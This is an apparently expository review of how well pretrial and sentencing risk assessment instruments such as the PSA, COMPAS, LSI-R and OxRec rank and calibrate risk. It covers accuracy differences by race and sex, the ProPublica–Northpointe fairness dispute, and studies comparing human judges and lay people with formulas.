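If a court had instead jailed everyone with a 5 or a 6, it would have held 108 people, 23 of whom would otherwise have had a new arrest. It would have jailed the other 85 without preventing any arrests, and it would still have released 83 people who went on to be arrested. A random selection of 108 people would have included 11 or 12 who would otherwise have had a new arrest, so the instrument does about twice as well as chance.

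The scale is more useful for deciding whom to release. The 449 people with a score of 1 or 2 make up nearly half the group, and only 6% of them were arrested again. A court that routinely jails people with these scores could use the figures to justify releasing more of them, if the people it now jails resemble the people Kentucky released.

Researchers in this field commonly call an AUC of 0.65 "good". On the scale that Zottola and colleagues use, which Desmarais and two co-authors published in 2016, an AUC below 0.55 is poor, 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is good, and 0.71 or more is excellent. According to DeMichele and colleagues, these bands come from an analysis of criminal justice instruments, so "good" means good compared with other such instruments, not accurate enough to justify jailing anyone.

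The labels also exaggerate small differences. Pennington County's 0.55 for failure to appear was rated "poor" (presumably because it was just under 0.55 before rounding), while Pierce County's 0.56 counts as "fair", though nobody deciding a bail case could notice a difference that small.

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) avoids such labels because published cut-offs are inconsistent and an acceptable value depends on what a court does with the score. The same objection applies to the Pretrial Justice Institute's cut-off of 0.7. An AUC of 0.65 may be high enough for deciding who gets a text message reminder but far too low for deciding who goes to jail.

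### Other instruments, before trial and at sentencing

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. It described the instruments' accuracy as typically good to excellent, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Its search ended in December 2018, before the failure-to-appear results from Pierce and Pennington Counties, which both fall well below that range.

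Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of 11 instruments that inform sentencing, covering 597,665 people. They put most weight on the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no authors who had helped build the instrument. AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of the 16 tested the LSI-R, and their combined AUC was 0.64. The highest combined AUC, 0.73, was for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use, but that figure comes from only two studies.

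There was little to review for some well-known instruments. COMPAS had one large independent study, of 25,009 people on parole. Only its developers had validated the Ohio Risk Assessment System. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible study of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, Virginia's sentencing instrument.

Few of these studies followed people whom a judge had just sentenced with the help of a score. Many began when someone started probation or left prison. Most AUCs were 0.70 or higher in the studies that collected data before sentencing, but several of those studies were small. The total of 597,665 people therefore overstates how much evidence there is about sentencing. The evidence does show that these instruments rank people better than chance, and that the LSI-R, which has the most large independent tests, performs about as well as the PSA did in Kentucky.

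### What blurs the figures

The gap between arrests and actual crime, which critics of the instruments stress, can make an AUC too low or too high. If police missed crimes at random, some people counted as law-abiding would be offenders with high scores, and the AUC would understate how well the instrument ranks people by actual offending. But police may watch people with long records more closely and so catch more of their crimes, in which case the AUC would be too high.

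In their defence of pretrial instruments, Desmarais and colleagues recommend that researchers also check scores against convictions, filed charges and self-reported crimes. Using convictions or charges would exclude some wrongful arrests, but both usually begin with an arrest. Only self-reports could reveal crimes the police missed, though people may not report them honestly.

Researchers also miss some arrests. Those studying Kane and McLean Counties in Illinois had no statewide records, so they could not count arrests made elsewhere. Fazel and colleagues found a similar problem in 10 of the 16 main studies they reviewed, which usually used data from only one state. This was one reason they rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias. However, they used a checklist designed for medical research and accept that its standards may be too strict for studies of crime.

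Because of the selective labels problem, an AUC describes only the people a court released. Pierce County held 36% of its defendants until their cases ended. Of those it held, 16% had the top score of 6 for new arrest, compared with 6% of those it released. A judge who releases someone with the top score may have a good reason to trust that person, such as a new job that is not in the record. If so, the released high scorers are safer than the detained ones, and the AUC is lower than it would be for all defendants.

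The AUC can also be too high. In Fulton County, nearly 40% of the people held throughout had a low failure-to-appear score of 1 or 2. If judges held them because of warning signs that the PSA does not record, the study leaves out some of the instrument's worst mistakes, which are people with low scores who would have missed court if released.

Supervision could also make an instrument appear to rank people less accurately than it does. Suppose an instrument correctly identifies someone as likely to miss court, and the judge responds by ordering weekly phone calls. If the calls work, the person turns up and the prediction looks wrong.

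This may have happened in some places, but it does not easily explain the results so far. Pierce County's judges had not seen the PSA, yet its AUCs for failure to appear and new arrest were lower there than in Kentucky, where courts were already using it. Pierce County's judges could still have ordered closer supervision for people with long records, however. New Jersey ties the level of supervision to the score, and the ranking there remained strong. Of people with a new-arrest score of 1, 9% faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 53% of people with a score of 6.

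Fazel and colleagues found that AUCs tended to be higher when samples were small and when an instrument's developers were among the study's authors. The second problem partly applies to their own example of a better instrument, OxRec, whose AUC of 0.76 comes from a study that Fazel led.

The main PSA studies are only partly independent. DeMichele and colleagues did not build the PSA, but the foundation that paid for its development gave them the Kentucky data, and the developers had already determined each defendant's risk factors. The same foundation, by then called Arnold Ventures, supported the Pierce County study, and the MacArthur Foundation funded the one in Pennington County. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results, and the weak failure-to-appear figure from Pierce County suggests that the researchers there were willing to publish unfavorable results. A stronger test would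 be for an outside team to recalculate the Kentucky scores from raw court records.

### Accuracy by race and sex

An instrument may rank one group well and another badly, which an overall AUC would not show. The table gives AUCs by group from three of the studies.

| Place and group | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Black defendants | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
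| Kentucky, white defendants | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Pierce County, people of colour | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pierce County, white defendants | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pennington County, Native Americans | 0.48 | 0.61 | – |
| Pennington County, white defendants | 0.64 | 0.65 | – |
| Kentucky, women | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Kentucky, men | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pierce County, women | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
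| Pierce County, men | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Pennington County, women | 0.52 | 0.62 | – |
| Pennington County, men | 0.56 | 0.64 | – |

For new arrests, the racial gaps in ranking accuracy are small and do not consistently favour one group. The largest is in Pennington County, where the scale ranked white defendants slightly more accurately than Native American defendants. In Kentucky and Pierce County, it was slightly less accurate for white defendants.

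The failure-to-appear scale ranked Native Americans in Pennington County, who made up 63% of the cases, slightly worse than guessing would (AUC 0.48). Among Native Americans with a score of 1, the lowest-risk score, only 43% made all their court dates, compared with 60% of those with a 6. White defendants followed the expected pattern, with 84% of those at a score of 1 making all their dates and 53% of those at a 6. The scale's poor overall result in the county therefore comes largely from its failure with Native Americans. Zottola and colleagues suggest that studying how judges override the PSA might help explain the differences between groups, but they had no data to test this.

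The PSA was better at ranking white defendants by risk of violent arrest than at ranking others, by about 0.04 in both Kentucky and Pierce County. DeMichele and colleagues report that neither difference is statistically significant, but they counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times. Researchers more often use one in 20, a threshold Kentucky's difference would easily meet. The stricter threshold makes sense for Kentucky's huge sample, but it could miss a real difference among Pierce County's 4,111 people. Since the gap is in the same direction in both places, it is worth testing again in a larger sample.

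Differences in how well the instruments rank men and women are mostly small. The clearest problem is again in Pennington County, where the AUC for failure to appear among women was 0.52, too close to 0.5 to rule out chance. *Where's the Bias* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reported no evidence that the PSA was biased by sex in Kentucky.

In their review of pretrial instruments, Desmarais and colleagues found that accuracy was generally comparable across racial groups, but notably lower for defendants of colour in three comparisons. Even when an instrument has the same AUC for two groups, a given score may correspond to a different risk in each.

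### Whether richer methods would rank people better

Short checklists rank people only moderately well, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning does better. Kentucky's figures give some idea of how much it could help. The PSA has only six possible scores, so it leaves a fifth of the pairs described above tied. A research algorithm gives finer probabilities and could break those ties. If it broke every tie correctly and changed nothing else, the AUC would rise from 0.65 to 0.75, though in practice it would get some of them wrong. To raise the AUC above 0.75, it would also have to correct pairs that the PSA now ranks the wrong way round.

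Some of the PSA's weights, which were fitted to data from many jurisdictions, may not be the best ones for a particular state. Defendants aged 22 or younger get two points towards the new-arrest score, but in Kentucky they were no more likely than older defendants to be arrested again. The points may still be justified, because young people have had less time to build up a record, so age may matter when comparing two people with equally long records.

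More information does not always improve predictions either. The federal courts' researchers collected unscored details such as education, employment and home ownership alongside the scored items in their instruments. DeMichele and colleagues cite a later analysis in which adding these details improved predictions by an insignificant amount. In another study, summarised by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, researchers recalculated the PSA's new-arrest score using between one and ten years of criminal history instead of a lifetime's. The shorter histories predicted just as well, and fewer Black defendants were classified as high risk.

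Language models could in principle use information that checklists don't record, such as the text of a police report. Researchers have tested a language model on cases from the Dane County trial.

Zottola and colleagues think other information could help in Pennington County, and recommend assessing circumstances that can change, such as drug use or mental health, alongside the PSA. A recent review of research on Indigenous people, which they cite, found that instruments using such factors predicted better than those relying on fixed facts about the past. The PSA's developers found that such information did not improve their predictions, but they used pooled data from many places, and a factor that adds little overall could still matter for one group. Critics such as Starr object that counting unemployment or unstable housing against defendants penalises them for being poor, so a court might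 have to decide whether a somewhat better ranking justifies using such factors.

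## Whether predicted risks match what happens

A judge deciding whether someone is dangerous enough to jail needs to know how large that person's risk is. Even a good ranking does not provide this, so calibration matters as well.

### How researchers check calibration

Researchers sort people into groups by predicted risk, then compare each group's predicted risk with the share who later had the outcome. They often plot the results as a calibration curve, with predicted risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. If the predictions are right, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the instrument understated the risk.

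The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size. The ratio of expected to observed outcomes shows the direction of the error. A ratio above 1 means that the instrument predicted more failures than occurred.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each person's predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). For someone with a predicted 40% risk of missing court, the squared difference is 0.36 if they miss it and 0.16 if they attend. Lower scores are better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise them.

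Validation studies seldom report any of these figures. Fazel and colleagues found a measure of calibration in only two of 36 studies. Both tested Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending. It predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were in one study and 1.3 times as many in the other, though the second sample was small enough that chance could explain the error. Reporting is no better for patients leaving forensic psychiatric hospitals. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* found that 41 of 50 studies gave only an AUC.

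### Scores that come without a probability

Risk assessment instruments often don't state a probability that can be checked against outcomes. A judge who receives the PSA gets a printout with the scores, the nine factors, the criminal history behind them and the local framework's recommendation, according to *Triage Score* (2026). None of these is a probability. If a defendant scores 5 for failure to appear, no later event can show that the 5 was too high. Researchers can only check whether people with a 5 fail to appear more often than people with a 4.

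Researchers can also check whether each step up the scale brings a similar rise in failures, as a judge might assume. In the Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), the steps on the new-arrest scale were roughly even, but there was weak evidence that the steps on the failure-to-appear scale were uneven.

In New Mexico, people with higher PSA scores were more likely to miss court or have a new offence, as the instrument predicts. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed 10,872 felony cases from two of the state's judicial districts. The share of people who made their court dates fell with each increase in score, from 90% at a score of 1 to 48.5% at a score of 6. The share with no new offence fell from 92% to about 60%.

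Violence was harder to predict. Of people with a violence flag, 12.7% had a new violent offence, compared with 4.7% of people without one. The flag's AUC was 0.584, which is low partly because the flag sorts people into only two groups.

Severson and colleagues had no predicted probabilities to compare with these rates. The closest substitutes are the rates from the PSA's original development data, which a judge might easily take as a guide to what the scores mean.

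Example – using the developers' rates in New Mexico

| Score | Missed court, developers' data | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, developers' data | New arrest or charge, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 15% | 16.8% | 15% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 27.2% | 23% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 31% | 36.7% | 30% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 35% | 50.0% | 48% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 40% | 51.5% | 55% | 40.4% |

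The expected calibration error is 4.6 percentage points for missed court dates and 4.2 for new arrests. The developers' rates are too low overall for missed court dates, predicting that about 2,160 people would miss court when about 2,660 did (a predicted-to-actual ratio of 0.81). They are too high overall for new arrests, predicting about 2,570 people with a new arrest when there were about 2,120 (a ratio of 1.21).

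For missed court dates, the old rates give a Brier score of 0.169. Assigning everyone the sample's average risk of 24.5% would give 0.185, and using New Mexico's own rate for each risk score would give 0.165. The old rates therefore keep about four-fifths of the improvement that comes from knowing a person's risk score.

The averages look small because most people have low scores, where the two sets of rates nearly agree. At scores of 5 and 6, where a judge is most likely to consider detention, the gaps are 11 to 15 points.

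New Mexico's figures also have weaknesses. The researchers dropped four-fifths of their 53,268 original cases, largely because jail records were missing or unreliable. Some jails kept their release logs by hand. The study was meant to cover only people the court had released, but its summary lists only 83.4% of them as released. If the others were in jail, they could not miss court or commit a crime outside, so the true failure rates among released people are higher than the table shows.

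The share of people who missed court also differed between the two districts, at 35% in the First District, which includes Santa Fe, and 21% in the Thirteenth. The scale ranked people about equally well in both, with AUCs of 0.704 and 0.700. Defendants in the First District scored about half a point higher on average, but each additional point on the scale corresponds to a rise of only about eight percentage points in the rate of missed court, so the higher scores probably explain about four of the 14 percentage points between the districts. A single statewide probability for each score would therefore probably be wrong in at least one of them.

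### Rates that change over time

Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, has used the PSA for felony cases since 2017, and researchers have tested it there twice. *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study, Report in Brief* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) followed 10,289 cases up to March 2020 and found that 22.9% of people failed to appear and 19.0% had a new offence. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) extended the data to June 2023, for a total of 22,387 cases, and found overall rates of 25.1% and 19.2%.

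The failure-to-appear rate rose from 19.7% in cases opened before the Covid-19 pandemic to 29.7% in those opened during it and 33.5% in the 827 opened afterwards, a much larger change than the overall rate shows. Rates of new offences did not change significantly.

Severson and Ferguson attribute the rise mainly to a March 2022 order by the New Mexico Supreme Court, which made status hearings mandatory for defendants who were not in custody. Courts held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. Each one gave a defendant another court date to miss. But the order cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate had already reached 27.4% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2021. Cases were also taking longer, which would have given people more time to fail.

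The scale ranked defendants about equally well in both studies, with an AUC for failure to appear of 0.641 in the first and 0.664 in the second. A county that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the risk at each score was rising.

An instrument will overstate risk if the risk has fallen since its data were collected. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argue that bail reforms lower risk in this way, because courts now send text reminders, help people get to hearings and offer support before trial. They call the outputs of instruments built on data from before these changes "zombie predictions" because they revive old conditions. The PSA was built on data that end in 2011.

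Example – a court starts sending reminders

Suppose 40% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 6 used to miss court, as did 20% of people with a score of 3. The court then starts sending text reminders, which cut both rates by a quarter, to 30% and 15%.

The reminders don't change defendants' records, so every defendant's score stays the same. The scores may still rank defendants as well as before, but a judge who still thinks a score of 6 means a 40% risk may detain people whose risk is now 30%.

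Koepke and Robinson's argument about the mechanism is persuasive, but Bernalillo County shows that the error can go in either direction, because a reform that adds hearings can make old predictions too low. Courts therefore have to measure the risks again rather than assume that all of them have fallen.

A person's own risk changes too. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* found that predictions become steadily less accurate if they ignore how long someone has gone without offending.

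### Moving an instrument to a new place

OxRec, a tool built from Swedish records, gives a probability of violent reoffending after prison, so researchers can check its predictions directly against what happens. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested it on 1,770 people leaving prison for the Thames Valley area. It ranked them adequately by risk, with an AUC of 0.71, but it was badly calibrated, and the actual risk was two to three times what it predicted.

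Much of the error arose because the Swedish data counted people as reoffending only if they were convicted of violence, while the English data also counted those whom police suspected of it. Over two years, 21% of the Swedish group and 43% of the English group reoffended under these definitions.

Beaudry and colleagues then recalibrated the tool. They raised the baseline risk and rescaled the predictions to fit the English outcomes, without changing the weights of the individual factors. This largely fixed the problem, though the tool still slightly overstated the lowest risks and understated the highest. They could do this only because they had local outcomes. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, a study that recalibrated OxRec for the Netherlands, reports that other tools are being applied to new populations without recalibration.

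An instrument that gives a label can go wrong in the same way, though the error is harder to see. In *The key role of base rates*, a Swiss review, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) combined five studies of the LSI-R. On average, the instrument labelled 64.1% of the people who reoffended and 43.1% of those who did not as high risk. The researchers then calculated what the label would mean in populations with different base rates.

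Take 1,000 people in a place where 27% reoffend. The instrument labels about 173 of the 270 reoffenders as high risk, and about 315 of the other 730 people. Of the 488 people with the label, 35.5% reoffend. Repeating the calculation for other base rates gives these results:

| Base rate | Reoffend after a high-risk label | Reoffend after a low-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Austria) | 35.5% | 19.0% |
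| 41% (the LSI-R's original sample) | 50.8% | 30.6% |
| 53% (the Netherlands) | 62.6% | 41.7% |

By these figures, a Dutch offender labeled low-risk would be more likely to reoffend than an Austrian labeled high-risk. The exact percentages are uncertain because the calculation assumes that the instrument detects the same share of reoffenders everywhere, and the five studies did not all use the same cutoff score for "high risk". But any imperfect instrument with a fixed detection rate will show the same pattern.

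These differences matter for proposals that tie detention to a score. Slobogin proposes a threshold of 5 on the new-arrest scale, which meets his standard of about a 45% risk on the developers' figures. In Bernalillo County, the rate of new offences was 29.5% at a score of 5 and 30.2% at 6, the highest score, so no score would meet his standard there. Slobogin requires local validation, which would reveal this problem. However, the county's rates cover only people whom judges released, often under supervision. The people they detained might have had higher rates if released.

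### What judges read into a label

If a printout shows only "high risk" or "5 out of 6", the judge has to estimate the probability of reoffending, and evidence suggests that people tend to guess too high. Weber and colleagues cite research in which both mock jurors and professional judges overestimated the risk even when they were shown the actual rates.

A judge who took the PSA's violence flag to mean that violence was likely would greatly overestimate the risk. The share of flagged people with a new violent arrest or offence was about 8% in the developers' data, about 9% in Bernalillo County and 12.7% in the two other New Mexico districts. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that 99% of defendants deemed high risk for violence in Cook County, Illinois, did not go on to commit any.

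A high score for new arrest can also mislead a judge who is concerned about serious crime, because it covers offences of very different seriousness. In Bernalillo County, about 30% of people with the top score had a new offence, but fewer than 3% faced a charge in the three most serious classes of felony.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Severson and colleagues suggest giving judges predicted probabilities along with the scores, and stating how uncertain those probabilities are. Weber and colleagues prefer to report how a person compares with other offenders, for example as a percentile, because expected rates transfer badly between populations. A percentile avoids a false probability, but it leaves the judge to guess how risky the whole group is. Local rates that the court updates regularly would meet both concerns, if the court has good enough records to produce them.

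Risk estimates can be wrong even when they are based on local data. Severson and Ferguson fitted a curve to the Bernalillo County results, assuming that each extra point multiplied the odds of a new offence by the same amount. For white defendants with a score of 6, the curve predicted a rate of about 43%, but the observed rate was 31%. Reporting the observed rate for each score would have avoided this error.

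Judges also don't necessarily use a probability as the instrument's developers intend. In one experiment, 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers read about a defendant whose estimated risk was either a single figure of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range from 30% to 50%. The presentation made no difference to their decisions. Participants interpreted the figures subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky.

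### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about calibration concerns race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and checked whether each person was charged with a new offence within two years.

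Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black people because its errors tended to overestimate their risk and underestimate white people's risk.

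Northpointe, the instrument's developer, replied that ProPublica should have looked at how often people with a given score reoffend, because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Those rates were similar for the two groups. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same data. They can differ because the base rates differed between the two groups. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new charge.

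Example – one label, two groups

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of people with a high-risk label reoffend and 20% of people with a low-risk label do, so the labels are equally well calibrated for each group. But more people in Group A have the high-risk label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk label and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
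| Low-risk label | 500 | 750 |
| Low-risk label and reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| High-risk label among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low-risk label among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Among people who would never reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in Group B.

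Now suppose the developers change the instrument so that Group B has the same error rates as Group A. It must label as high risk 75% of Group B's 300 reoffenders, or 225 people, and a third of the 700 who don't reoffend, or about 233. A person labeled high risk then has a 49% chance of reoffending in Group B and a 60% chance in Group A, even though the error rates match.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that no choice of numbers avoids this. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *V* the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the instrument misses. The instrument correctly labels a share *p*(1 − *M*) of the whole group as high risk. For every *V* correct labels there are 1 − *V* wrong ones, so multiplying by (1 − *V*)/*V* gives the share of the group with a wrong high-risk label. Dividing by 1 − *p*,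 the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

If two groups have the same *V* and the same *M* but different base rates *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the instrument's high-risk labels are never wrong (*V* is 1) and there are no false positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's predictions, so removing the instrument would not remove the conflict among these three measures.

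The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. In Bernalillo County they were close, with new offences in 20.9% of Black defendants' cases, 19.6% of Hispanic defendants' and 19.5% of white defendants'. Severson and Ferguson compared failure rates at each PSA score, which is the right test of calibration, and found mostly small differences between groups. The main exception was that Native American defendants tended to have fewer new offences than others with the same score. Severson and Ferguson describe the PSA as reasonably calibrated by race because its AUCs were similar across groups, but AUCs measure ranking, not calibration. Among Black defendants, those with a violence flag were not significantly more likely than those without one to have a new violent offence.

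Severson and colleagues could not run the comparison in the two other New Mexico districts because courts there had not recorded race in 64.6% of cases. Even with better records, the comparison would rely on arrests and charges, which may not reflect crime equally well for every group.

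## People and formulas given the same task

The most direct way to find out whether people or formulas predict better is to give both the same cases and compare their predictions with what happened.

### Clinicians and formulas

*Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) traces the debate to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl argued that people can turn facts about a person into a prediction only by applying an explicit rule, such as an equation or a table, or by weighing the facts in their heads. In 19 of the 20 studies he reviewed that compared the two methods, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better.

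Researchers have suggested several reasons why a formula might predict better than a person. A formula uses only facts that have predicted the outcome before, and gives each a suitable weight. A person may form a first impression and then look for evidence to confirm it, which a formula does not do. Some instruments also include figures on how often similar people reoffended, which may correct clinicians' tendency to predict violence too often. Viljoen and colleagues point out that nobody has adequately tested these explanations.

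Early research found that clinicians were especially poor at predicting dangerousness. John Monahan, who later co-wrote the 2021 defence of pretrial instruments, reviewed the five studies available in 1981 and estimated that clinicians were right at most a third of the time. In 1983 the American Psychiatric Association cited such findings to the US Supreme Court and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the court rejected the argument.

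*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* explains that the one-third figure reflects false positives among people whom psychiatrists considered dangerous. Formulas also produce many false positives when the outcome is uncommon, so the figure is weaker evidence against psychiatrists than it seems. Palo Alto University reports that violence instruments are correct, on average, about 41% of the people they classify as high risk. The two figures come from different groups of people, so comparing them does not show whether psychiatrists or formulas predict better.

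### What the reviews found

Viljoen and colleagues reviewed existing reviews and found nine that compared structured and unaided predictions of offending. Six of the nine concluded that one approach was better, and all six favoured the structured methods. In the reviews that pooled results statistically, unaided judgement mostly had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.64, which is better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

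The team then examined the 46 studies behind these reviews and rated 41 of them as having a high risk of bias. Almost two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 12 had tested people and an instrument on the same sample. Another nine compared people with research algorithms, and 25 tested people alone, so reviewers had to compare those people's accuracy with that of instruments tested on other samples.

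Many of the studies had no actual predictions from people. In 19 of them, researchers inferred a prediction from a legal decision, for example by assuming that anyone recommended for release must have seemed low risk. Another 12 used substitutes such as a patient's general prognosis. Only 15 used explicit judgements of risk.

Some of the flaws favoured the formulas. Researchers had usually tested their formulas only on the people whose data they had used to build them. In a 1994 analysis that Viljoen and colleagues cite, formulas tested this way had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for those tested on new people.

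The clinicians were also at a disadvantage because most of them were making real decisions and may have prevented some of the violence they predicted. The researchers who made the structured ratings were not using them to manage anyone's case.

Viljoen and colleagues still expected instruments to prove more accurate, but thought the existing evidence was too weak to show this. They called for a review limited to direct comparisons, and later carried one out. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies containing 45,673 risk judgements. The researchers registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because of the results it gives.

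The team took 169 effect sizes from these studies. Each measures how strongly predictions are related to outcomes. Instruments predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better than unaided judgement. This advantage remained after the team accounted for risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

This is much stronger evidence than the older reviews provided, but a statistically significant difference can still be small. The result is also an average across many settings, so a court cannot use it to work out how much better the PSA would predict than its own judges.

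The setting matters because a psychiatrist who has treated someone for months does a different job from a judge who has a few minutes with a file. Of the 46 older studies, 18 concerned people in justice settings such as prisons and forensic hospitals. Most of the others concerned psychiatric patients or men in treatment for sexual offending. Some research does cover court professionals. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites an overview of several studies in which instruments and research algorithms outperformed judges and correctional officers.

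### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College challenged the idea that instruments predict better than people. They recruited about 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. The study used 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data, and 20 people judged each one, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

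Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that participants had seven facts about each defendant, covering sex, age, the current charge and earlier offences, compared with 137 for COMPAS. The majority view of the 20 participants was correct for 67% of defendants, and COMPAS was correct for 65.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 52%.

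Example – where the majority and COMPAS went wrong

The majority and COMPAS made the same prediction for 692 of the 1,000 defendants. Combining this with their accuracy gives the full breakdown:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 507 | 163 | 670 |
| Majority wrong | 145 | 185 | 330 |
| Total | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

The people and the formula were both wrong about 185 defendants, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some defendants evidently had records that led to wrong predictions by either method.

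Dressel concluded that courts' use of such instruments should be questioned. But the comparison depends on pooling 20 people's opinions, while a bail judge decides alone. Green and Chen (2019) note in *Disparate Interactions* that COMPAS was more accurate than individual participants, who were right 62% of the time on average. Still, this is a small advantage for a commercial product over an untrained person given seven facts about the defendant.

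PoliSciData's *Why Algorithms Still Beat Crowds at Predicting Recidivism* reports that a reanalysis of the same data favoured the algorithms. Zhiyuan Lin and three colleagues raised a larger challenge. They suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy, because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right and read little except facts that help to predict reoffending.

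Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 645 people, who made 32,250 predictions. They varied whether participants received feedback, how much they read about each defendant, and how common the outcome was. Participants gave a probability, which the researchers counted as a prediction of reoffending if it was above 50%. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants. For participants with feedback, it includes only their last 10 predictions, made after they had had time to learn.

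| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Research algorithm | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is arrested | 52% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference when about half the defendants had a new arrest, but it made a large difference for violent arrests, which only 11 in 100 defendants had. Participants without feedback were wrong about 40 defendants in every 100. At most 11 of those mistakes could be missed arrests, so at least 29 were false positives. These participants greatly overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

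*Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026) reports that people estimate risk better when given the base rate. This is compatible with the result from Lin and colleagues, who gave everyone the base rate and so could not test whether people would have done even worse without it.

COMPAS's 89% accuracy for violence is no higher than the accuracy of predicting that nobody would be violent. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, using only participants who received no feedback. They did this with two further groups of people whom officials had assessed with the LSI-R. One was 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, of whom 9% returned to prison or jail. The other was 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, of whom 29% had a new arrest.

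Some participants read a short description of each person, while others read a longer one covering the ten areas that the LSI-R scores, such as employment and substance use. With the short descriptions, participants generally ranked people about as well as a research algorithm given the same facts. The longer descriptions improved the algorithm's rankings but hardly changed the participants'.

Example – supervising the riskier half

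Suppose a probation service in the southwestern state can closely supervise 500 of every 1,000 people. About 90 of the 1,000 will return to prison or jail, so choosing 500 at random would include about 45 of them. Choosing based on the predictions of participants who read the longer descriptions would include about 52, compared with about 67 using the LSI-R and about 72 using the research algorithm.

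The formulas' advantage was smaller in the midwestern group. The half that participants thought riskiest included 57% of the people who reoffended, compared with 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the research algorithm.

Participants had the relevant facts in front of them, so failing to consider the right information cannot fully explain why the formula did better. They seem to have combined the facts badly, perhaps because people use only a few at a time. Dhami and Ayton (2001), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, gave invented cases to people who decide bail. A simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of these people.

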